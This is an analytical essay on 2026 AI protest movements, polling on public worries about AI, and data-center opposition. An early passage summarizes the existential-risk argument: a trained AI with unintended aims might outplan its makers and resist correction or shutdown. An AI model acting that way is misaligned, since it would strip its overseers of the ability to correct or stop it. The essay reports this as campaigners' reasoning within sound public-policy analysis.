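# Whether mass mobilization on AI turns into a general anti-AI movement

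## What does it mean for AI protest to become a general anti-AI movement?

AI protest is organized public action to stop, slow or control artificial intelligence. One strand, which dates from 2023, consists of people who think future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans, and who want governments to ban such systems before anyone builds them. These campaigns need many supporters because their opponents are well funded. Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026) puts one pro-AI political fund's projected spending on the 2026 US midterm elections at $200 million. But most people willing to march about AI have other complaints. They fear for their jobs, their electricity bills have gone up, or a developer wants to build a data center near their homes.

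KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a rally of about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October 2026. It was part of a walkout that a new nonprofit, Irreplaceable, organized across 50 US cities and campuses. An organizer from Stop the AI Race gave a speech, and signs in the crowd read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Everyone there wanted a freeze on AI development, but it is much less clear that they were all fighting the same thing. A campaign that grows by recruiting people worried about data centers' water use may end up fighting something other than what its founders feared.

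The founders feared superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Their reasoning was roughly that developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behavior line by line, and cannot yet reliably check what a system has learned to pursue. If a system had aims its makers did not intend and was better than they were at planning, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher who gave much the same account in lay terms and added that he knew it sounded like science fiction.

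Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is broader and also includes, for example, a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen. Some people in the AI industry share the fear of existential risk. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

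Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of training them. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, usually on condition that other developers or countries halt too. It would leave today's chatbots running. So a person can fear future AI and like the present kind, and some of the most committed protesters do. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a student who took up biology alongside astrophysics in the hope of extending human life, and who now thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold and volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, but Huck's reporter notes that she is not a technophobe. An illustrator whose clients have switched to image generators may instead hate the tools that exist and find talk of extinction absurd.

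### From an open letter to a walkout

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. That May Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI to hold street protests with a similar demand, but few people joined them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a community that mostly worked from the inside, through jobs at laboratories, in government and at think tanks. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said turnout at her protests was small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

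The letter also brought an older dispute into the open. Researchers in AI ethics had spent years documenting what are now often called present-day harms: biased decisions, surveillance, underpaid data work, and the use of other people's writing and art. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, replied that talk of powerful digital minds fed the companies' hype and drew attention away from what those companies were already doing. Many on the safety side thought these harms were real but small compared with extinction, and some were curt about it. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), published by jasmi.news, recounts an exchange in early 2025 in which the writer told safety people she was interested in AI's effect on work and was told, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." That is one anecdote, and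 she adds that some of the same organizations have since sought unlikely allies. There has been movement from the other side too. The title of *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, keeps the old suspicion of the companies while accepting that the danger is real.

Tactics escalated in 2025, when a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London office. The people involved changed in 2026. By April, according to jasmi.news, caring a lot about AI no longer meant knowing a lot about it. Within days of each other that month, a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data center. The suspected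 bomb-thrower had written about existential risk, while the shooter left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

Peaceful protest was growing over the same months, much of it against data centers. In August, more than 30 student activists rallied at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, where they talked about jobs, drinking water and elections. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group that helped prepare the action, counted 13 arrests. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about superintelligence. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article citing figures from the Guardian, reports that PauseAI gained 681 new volunteers that week.

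Irreplaceable had launched in August. According to KQED, its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* traces it to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risk. Its evidence is that one strategist works for both groups and that the founder of an AI-safety fellowship described Irreplaceable as originating there. Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI-safety funding, so its account deserves some caution. But the two accounts could both be right, in which case the widest alliance of 2026 is partly something that existential-risk campaigners set out to build.

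### Breadth of membership and breadth of demands

People who argue about whether this is a good idea tend to ask whether the movement should be "broad". The word covers two different things. One is how varied the members' reasons are. The other is how many things the coalition asks for. A coalition can be broad in either way without being broad in the other, which gives four combinations:

- Few reasons, one demand: the people whom Yeni Şafak quotes from PauseAI UK's London march came because of extinction or loss of control, and wanted a pause.
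- Many reasons, one demand: PauseAI US, as one of its organizers described it to Transformer, takes in anyone with any worry about AI, provided they back a pause.
- Many reasons, many demands: Irreplaceable campaigns for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", i.e. public decisions about where AI gets used, an economy that works for everyone, and a bar on systems that pose existential risks.
- Few reasons, many demands: a teachers' union whose concern is schooling arrives with a list about staffing, screens and classroom software.

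A big-tent coalition usually means an alliance with many reasons and many demands. Felix de Simone, the PauseAI US organizer, also calls his group a big tent, but it has only one demand. A narrow demand is a single specific request that people can endorse without agreeing on anything else.

Some of the disagreement looks smaller when a movement's demands are considered separately from its membership. Transformer contrasts de Simone with Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer who opposes building a mass movement on AI safety because he expects "untractable or misguided proposals" to muddy the policy debate. Leicht's complaint is about demands and de Simone's defense is about members, so both could be right unless a varied membership widens the demands whatever the organizers intend. Their disagreement seems to depend on whether that happens, which is a question about how coalitions behave that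 nobody can settle by definition.

The October walkout gives some reason to take the worry seriously. The national page carried one slogan, "Freeze AI Now", over the names of 22 partner groups, among them National Nurses United, the Women's March, Food & Water Watch and Stop the AI Race. Groups with many different reasons had formally backed one demand. But according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, the organizers wanted the freeze to last until the public had more say, a share in the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, so the single demand included three others as conditions for ending the freeze. The students at Florida A&M focused on surveillance, and one of them talked about software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees them. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*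 reports that the local organizer in Denver asked for a statewide moratorium and rules for data centers. At the Boston rally, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association listed his union's demands as "educators, not ed-tech", "schools, not screens", and "authentic, not artificial", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). These demands are all compatible with a freeze, but a legislator in Colorado and one in Massachusetts would have come away with rather different ideas of what the crowd wanted, and a Colorado data-center rule would do little about a model being trained somewhere else.

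A single demand doesn't have to be for a pause, either. Pull The Plug, a British direct-action group that began in January 2026, has called a march for 5 December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance, pressure on public services and damage to the environment, and invites people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade-union or student blocs. The group chiefly asks the government for binding citizens' assemblies on AI, in which juries of ordinary people would hear from experts and then decide. An assembly might vote for a pause, or it might vote for better copyright law and leave frontier training alone.

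### What would count as a general anti-AI movement

A general anti-AI movement would be a network of groups that opposes AI itself or the AI industry as a whole. It would need a shared identity, lasting links between organizations, sustained action, and a common target. Sociologists such as Mario Diani and Charles Tilly set similar criteria for any social movement, but the target is specific to this case.

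A shared identity means that the nurse and the superintelligence campaigner would call themselves by the same name and turn out for each other's causes. Links between organizations count as lasting if the organizations keep sharing staff, money or plans after an event ends. A row of logos on a web page is weak evidence of that. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* lists "build the base" as the task for 2026 and leaves "convene the coalition", with a shared federal agenda, to 2027. By the group's own timetable, the partners of the October walkout had not yet agreed on a program. The 681 volunteers in one alarming week could be the start of sustained action or a brief spike, and counting how many still turn up in a quiet month would help distinguish the two.

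The target is harder to define. If "AI as such" means the technology in every form, hardly any organized group claims to oppose it. Irreplaceable wants a world where AI "serves humanity". The group behind the March Against The Machines states in Pull The Plug's *About Us* that it is neither against tech nor anti-AI, and that it objects to Big Tech's undemocratic control. These self-descriptions are not conclusive, since campaigners have reasons to avoid the label "anti-AI", but they do fit the demands. The general mood may be closer to what jasmi.news calls AI populism, a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". On this view, who is imposing a chatbot on whom matters far more than whether it is useful.

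People can oppose the AI industry without opposing the technology, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about extinction. Common Dreams' *Wanted*, an opinion piece from September 2026, takes as its model the People's Party, which farmers and workers built in the late nineteenth century to fight the railroads and other concentrations of corporate power. The Populists wanted government ownership of the railroads, not fewer trains. In Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, the author Gil Durán similarly proposes taking AI out of private hands and letting the federal government direct its development. A movement could fully achieve this and barely reduce the existential risk, because public ownership would not make an uncontrollable superintelligence any safer.

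Widespread dislike of AI is not yet a movement of either kind. People who tell a pollster that AI frightens them, or who jeer at an AI-generated poster, have no tie to others who do the same. Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right both speak against unfettered AI development, but the *Wanted* essay, written from inside the opposition to AI, argues that such voices have no consolidated political power behind them.

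Separate campaigns on single issues fall short in a different way, since they have organization and concrete demands but no common target. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 43 cases in which people made specific demands of identifiable companies or authorities. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades, residents blocked data centers in Indiana and Missouri, and Google employees halted the company's contracts for Project Maven, a military AI program. The sample excludes manifestos and general discussion, so it can't be used to judge whether a wider movement exists. It does show that people can win significant demands without one, and the students did so without needing an opinion about AI in general, let alone about superintelligence. Pi and colleagues also found that such victories were often partial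 or reversible, and they recommend shared tools to connect isolated efforts and make their gains last. A common anti-AI identity is one way to connect them, though a shared pool of lawyers might work just as well.

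## What worries the public about AI, and do the worries go together?

A common anti-AI identity would be easier to build if the people angry about electricity bills also feared human extinction from AI. American pollsters have asked about both, and they keep finding more dislike of AI than enthusiasm for it. But they mostly publish results one question at a time. For example, 65% of adults see a high risk to jobs and 33% see a high risk of extinction, but those figures don't show whether the people in the second group are also in the first.

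### How negative Americans are

Between 27 February and 3 March, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings toward a list of people, institutions and places. 26% rated AI positively and 46% negatively, which placed it just below Immigration and Customs Enforcement and just above the Democratic Party. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited.

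According to Pew Research Center, the share of people mainly concerned about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The protests of 2026 grew while this measure of public concern barely moved. Young adults are a partial exception. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of people under 30 are now mainly concerned, the first majority in that age group.

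*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and shows that wording matters a lot. It uses only pollsters who recruit people at random and leaves out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3%. The five surveys are Pew's AI survey, NBC's poll, the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey behind Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

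| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 Feb–3 Mar, 1,000 registered voters | Feelings toward AI | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 Mar, 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in your daily life | 55% | 34% | none |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
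| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 Oct, 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | none |

The remaining poll in Roser's set, by Gallup and Bentley University, surveyed 3,270 adults in May and also found only 9% positive. The positive share was four times as high in the Ipsos poll as in the Pew or Gallup polls, but the answer options differed. Ipsos offered no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side, and quite a few seem to have picked "good".

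People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. A campaign that counts everyone who expects job losses as a potential recruit is probably including many people who expect only others to lose their jobs.

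### Why rankings of worries disagree

Worry about human extinction from AI appears very high in some polls and very low in others. In its September poll, Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. About two weeks later, Ipsos gave people a list of possible consequences of AI and asked how high the risk of each was. AI hacking secure computer systems came top, with 73% calling it a high risk, followed by job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and rising inequality (54%). Human extinction came last, at 33%.

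A campaigner could therefore say, accurately, either that three-quarters of Americans worry about AI threatening human survival or that extinction is the risk they rate lowest. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked about concern and Ipsos asked, more or less, about likelihood. Concern and likelihood go together for most worries, but they can differ widely for extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of everyone dying has good reason to be very concerned but might still hesitate to call the risk "high".

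When Quinnipiac asked people in September to choose which worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. The share who take rogue AI seriously could be higher than 33%, since people very worried about both still had to name one.

Which worry ranks first also depends on which worries a survey lists. Campaigners often cite the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as evidence that existential risk ranks at the bottom. The leading worry in that survey was AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss. The Annenberg survey asked about 13 areas, which didn't include extinction. Personal privacy rated worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online (61% negative) and jobs (58%) came next, though the order is approximate because Annenberg asked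 about some areas in spring and others in summer. Privacy also rated worse than jobs in a Fox News poll of voters, where 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Because the surveys offered different options, their rankings are poor evidence that Europeans care about relationships and Americans about data.

None of these questions measures how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. NBC asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country from nine options, ranging from inflation to abortion. AI was not on the list, and only 1% volunteered some other issue as their first choice. That is weak evidence about AI, because people rarely name issues outside a list they are given. But it shows how a public that mostly distrusts AI can complete an election survey without the subject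 coming up. An open question, which people answer in their own words, has the opposite bias to a leading closed one, because it captures their foremost concerns and misses worries that are real but secondary.

Questions about policy produce the largest majorities. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what US companies should do, 30% said stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports in its headline that Americans want development slowed but not stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

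Roughly 77% favor slowing or stopping AI, while 33% see a high risk of extinction. These figures come from separate polls, but a gap of more than 40 points is far too big to be sampling error. Many people who would accept a slowdown must have some other reason, or no clear reason. This helps a group like PauseAI US, which accepts members with any motive as long as they back a pause. But those people may not hold firmly to the demand, since agreeing with a pollster takes no commitment.

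In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, reported a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The researchers then measured how willing participants were to take action. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

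Job loss is among the most common worries in the polls, but in the trial it moved people much less than environmental harm did. Apparently a worry can be widespread without making people want to act. The trial is a better guide to mobilization than any of the poll questions about concern, but it measures how the average reader responds to a short text. Campaigns usually start with unusual people, and those who marched in London because they were worried about extinction were presumably not average readers.

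### Do the same people hold several worries?

Published totals set a minimum for the overlap between two worries. If *a*% of people hold one worry and *b*% hold the other, at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent must hold both. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, so at least 60% or so must have given both answers. In the Ipsos poll, at least 38% must have been worried about both hacking and job losses.

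Adding the percentages doesn't show whether the same people worry about job losses and extinction, the pair that matters most to existential-risk campaigners. The shares who see a high risk of each, 65% for job losses and 33% for extinction, add up to 98%, so it is possible that nobody holds both views. It is also possible that everyone who sees a high risk of extinction sees a high risk to jobs. Finding the actual overlap would require cross-tabulating individual answers.

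There are hints that the worries cluster, since the same groups tend to score high on several of them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Democrats more negative than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs (66% to 50%), the environment (58% to 37%), children's safety (66% to 57%) and privacy (74% to 65%). Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI in general. But group averages can mislead, because Democrats could be more worried on every count even if the ones who fear for the climate are not the ones who fear extinction.

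Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the AP-NORC story, holds both worries. His main concern is jobs, including his own, and he can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines set out to kill everyone. He is only one person, but a big-tent coalition hopes to find people like him. It would also have to overcome the sense of powerlessness he described to the reporter: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

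Democrats are only modestly more likely than Republicans to be concerned about AI, but much more likely to be very concerned. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports almost the same split from mid-September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. But YouGov uses the kind of opt-in panel that Roser excluded. If the people who join campaigns are mainly the very worried, an anti-AI movement could lean well to the left of the public whose concern it claims to represent.

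Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic than non-users about its overall effect, but about as worried about privacy and jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap persisted after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other traits. But 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected harm to privacy, and 57% and 58% expected harm to jobs. People's overall opinion of AI therefore seems to be at least partly separate from their worries about particular harms. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and thinks AI will be fine for the country on balance could still be easy to recruit for a campaign about surveillance.

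### Are people who oppose data centers objecting to AI?

Companies train and run AI in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Opposition to data centers is the most organized of the popular complaints, so whether a general anti-AI movement forms depends a lot on whether that opposition is really about AI.

Gallup found this spring that about seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near where they live. In March, Quinnipiac found 65% against building "an AI data center" in their community and 24% in favor. Annenberg, which polled from mid-February to 20 March, found 49% opposed to "new data centers" in their area and 21% in favor. Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did. Since support was about the same in both polls, this extra option, rather than the missing word "AI", could account for most of the difference in opposition.

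Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and is known for rebutting exaggerated claims about its environmental impact, thinks the backlash against data centers is mostly about the buildings themselves. His main evidence is a poll by Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, in which opponents of data centers explained their opposition in their own words. Very few gave a reason that belongs to what Masley calls the AI safety worldview. He infers that most are reacting to claims about data centers' effects on the environment and the economy, and that someone's view of data centers reveals little about their view of advanced AI. He adds that opponents could still become allies.

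In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to data centers rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. Most respondents took part both times. Among these 1,241 people, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not change detectably (−1.4 points, −5.1 to +2.3). A growing dislike of AI therefore did not cause the four-month rise in opposition. Some of the largest increases came among Republicans (39% to 54%) and people aged 65 and over (41% to 57%), and neither group became more pessimistic about AI.

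In the summer survey, 60.6% of adults opposed local data centers, but only 39.5% expected AI to be bad for the country. Even if everyone who was pessimistic about AI also opposed the data centers, that leaves 21% of adults, or about a third of opponents, who opposed them without expecting AI to be a net harm. Among heavy users of AI, the share is at least half of opponents. Many of these people expected equal good and bad effects, so they didn't necessarily like AI, but dislike of it can't easily explain their opposition. Opposition was also similar among non-users (64%) and heavy users (60%), although those groups disagreed sharply about AI itself.

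There are still reasons to think the backlash is partly about AI. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds opposed building new data centers anywhere in the US, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Someone in Oregon who objects to a data center in Georgia isn't worried about hearing it. She might be worried about national electricity prices or the climate, but it seems at least as likely that she dislikes what the data center is for. And although Annenberg's figures show that attitudes toward AI did not drive the recent rise in opposition, they are much weaker evidence about why 49% were already opposed in the spring.

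Masley's category is also narrow, because it counts only answers that fit the AI safety worldview. It would miss someone who opposes a data center because she thinks AI will take her job, which is an objection to AI but has nothing to do with losing control of superintelligence. Quinnipiac's March poll can't show how many opponents object to AI, because the only reasons it offered them were electricity costs (72% said this was part of their reason), water use (64%) and noise (41%).

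So Masley is probably right that few people oppose data centers because of existential risk, and right that local harms matter a great deal. But these polls don't establish the stronger claim that opposition is "mostly about data centers, not AI." A simple experiment could help test that claim by describing the same building, with the same water and power use, to two random groups, and telling one that it will store hospital records and the other that it will train AI models. Any difference in opposition would be due to AI.

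### Does one worry crowd out another?

The dispute of 2023 was partly about whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms already happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that it does into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk causes the hype and investment critics blame on it, but the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Another is that the hype takes attention away from present-day harms, which doesn't automatically follow.

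The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people less worried about its other risks. They ran three preregistered survey experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present-day harms. Participants were more worried about present-day harms than about catastrophe throughout.

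This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that fearing extinction more means worrying about deepfakes less. Annenberg's panel, which was not an experiment, supports the same conclusion. Opposition to data centers rose sharply over four months, but the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI did not fall (it went from 65% to 68%, within the margin of error). The other worries didn't rise with opposition to data centers either, so the panel gives little support to a coalition's hope that anger about one issue will spread to the rest.

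Hoes and Gilardi tested whether worry about extinction displaces worry about AI's present-day harms. Existential-risk campaigners fear the reverse, that worry about things like water bills will displace worry about extinction. Since people held both worries at once in the study, they can probably do so in the reverse case too, but this is an inference that the study did not test.

Neither direction is much evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those are limited. Reading one more headline takes a survey participant a few seconds, but a campaign group with five staff can't add a data-center project without taking someone off other work, and a legislature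 has time for only so many AI bills in a session. The same voter could stay worried about both jobs and extinction while the organization she joined stopped working on one of them.

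## Is a general anti-AI movement already forming?

By November 2026 the United States had a large and fairly successful movement against data centers, and some smaller campaigns about other effects of AI. Some of these groups sign the same statements and attend the same rallies. The four criteria for a general anti-AI movement are shared identity, lasting links, sustained action and a common target. The data-center campaign does well on sustained action, but the groups as a whole do badly on shared identity, and elections have set some of them against each other.

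### Who is organized, and against whom

Most of the organized opposition comes from six constituencies.

| Constituency | Examples | Typical demand | Main opponent | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center opponents | Memphis Community Against Pollution, Food & Water Action, Humans First | Block, limit or set conditions on a project | Developers and the officials who approve them | About 840 groups in 49 states |
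| Unions | National Nurses United, Teamsters, SAG-AFTRA | A say in how employers use AI | Employers | Millions of members, who mostly joined for other reasons |
| Artists | Authors Guild, Human Artistry Campaign | Consent and payment for use of their work | AI developers, studios | National groups that rely on lawsuits and contracts |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether | Protections for minors who use chatbots | Chatbot companies | A few national groups and some bereaved families |
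| Campaigners against deepfakes | Cyber Civil Rights Initiative | Criminal penalties, quick removal of images | Makers of "nudify" apps, slow platforms | Small groups with support in both parties |
| Existential-risk groups | PauseAI, Stop the AI Race, Future of Life Institute | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence | Frontier AI companies | About 200 people at a record US protest in March 2026 |

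Several of these groups have made gains without opposing AI in general. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike stops studios from treating AI output as a writer's work but lets writers use AI if the studio agrees. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, after a judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that Meta, one of the largest AI developers, also supported. The law requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

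The constituencies overlap somewhat. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the March protest in San Francisco, the largest AI-safety protest in US history at that point. Most people the reporter met there feared an AI takeover, but several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a joint declaration of AI priorities endorsed by Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank. Two of its priorities were "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". A nurse could take the first to mean that a hospital shouldn't let software overrule her, while someone from PauseAI could take it to mean a ban on superintelligence. The Inquirer adds that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme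 fears.

### From a township meeting to the ballot

On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta, that needed an exemption from the zoning rules. The township has about 8,000 residents, and about three of them usually attend these meetings. According to Understanding AI, more than a hundred people spoke against the plan, almost two-thirds of the speakers brought up water, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. An organizer said the crowd included goths with nose rings and grandmothers with walkers. The developer withdrew its application that December.

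Local opponents of data centers have a kind of influence that other critics of AI lack. A developer usually needs permission to build from a council or zoning board, whose members have to face their neighbors. Residents of Howell have no similar influence over whether Meta trains a more capable model.

Data Center Watch, a research group that sells reports on opposition to data centers, counts projects that local campaigns have blocked or delayed. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the total for 2025 at $156 billion or more. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone. The figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion for April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). A delayed project may still go ahead, so these totals overstate what opponents have stopped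 for good. Tom's Hardware also reports that the biggest cloud companies still expected to invest $745 billion in 2026.

Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March, according to Fortune (2026), and then barely grew, to 843 in the second quarter. Perhaps most places with a project to fight already had a group by March. Some of the earlier jump may have come from Data Center Watch getting better at finding groups that already existed.

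Some of these groups don't think of themselves as fighting AI. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the current opposition largely to Memphis, where Black-led organizations such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The article places their campaign in a much older struggle over environmental racism, in which Black activists have demanded a say in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities. These organizations would presumably have objected to a steel mill with the same emissions.

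On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided between 41 and 45 local measures on data centers (counts differ), and the only known defeat for opponents of data centers was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mother Jones reports that 77% of voters sided against data centers. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which advises developers on the results, describes many of the measures as targeted, with limits that apply only above 25 megawatts of power demand, for example, or only for 180 days. Mother Jones therefore overstates their scope when it describes every successful measure as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities.

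These votes are clearer evidence than candidate elections because people were voting only on data centers. But more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so most of the places that voted already had organized opponents. Even organized opponents can lose, as they did in Harwood. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that construction there had begun within a month of residents learning about the project. The mayor and the chamber of commerce then urged a "no" vote, partly to protect tax revenue, and about three-quarters of voters voted no.

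Residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, by contrast, got legal help from a group called Conserve Ohio without having to join anything larger. They had already pushed a developer into withdrawing a zoning request for a $900 million data center, but they kept going. Conserve Ohio's lawyers drafted an amendment that would prohibit data centers above 25 megawatts. According to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, the measure qualified for the ballot with 17 signatures to spare, and more than 76% of voters then backed it.

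### The Humans First protests of July 2026

The first attempt to turn the local fights into a nationwide event came from the right. Humans First is a self-described conservative organization that says it wants an "America First AI policy". Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement against taxes and government overreach that emerged in 2009. She told Axios that the battle over data centers shows the same disconnect between elites and the base that produced the Tea Party. In mid-June the group had at least 13 rallies planned for 18 July, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). On the day there were 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18.

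Many of the protests seem to have been tiny. Reuters found about a dozen people in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in California's Imperial County, in heat above 100°F. Local organizers said turnout in Atlanta and some rural areas was lower than they had expected, though the group's spokesman said he was thrilled. Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* reported 12 to 15 people in Charles Town, West Virginia, nearly all senior citizens. Nobody published a national headcount. If those four events were typical, the total would have been about 3,000, but four events are a poor sample, and a few big rallies could raise the total a lot.

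The evening in Howell probably drew more people than those four events combined. That fits the rest of Reuters' account, in which the Atlanta protesters had traveled from the smaller towns where the largest data centers are being built. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*, reports that only 8% of data center opponents live near one. But people seem much more willing to give up an evening or a Saturday when there is a particular project to stop.

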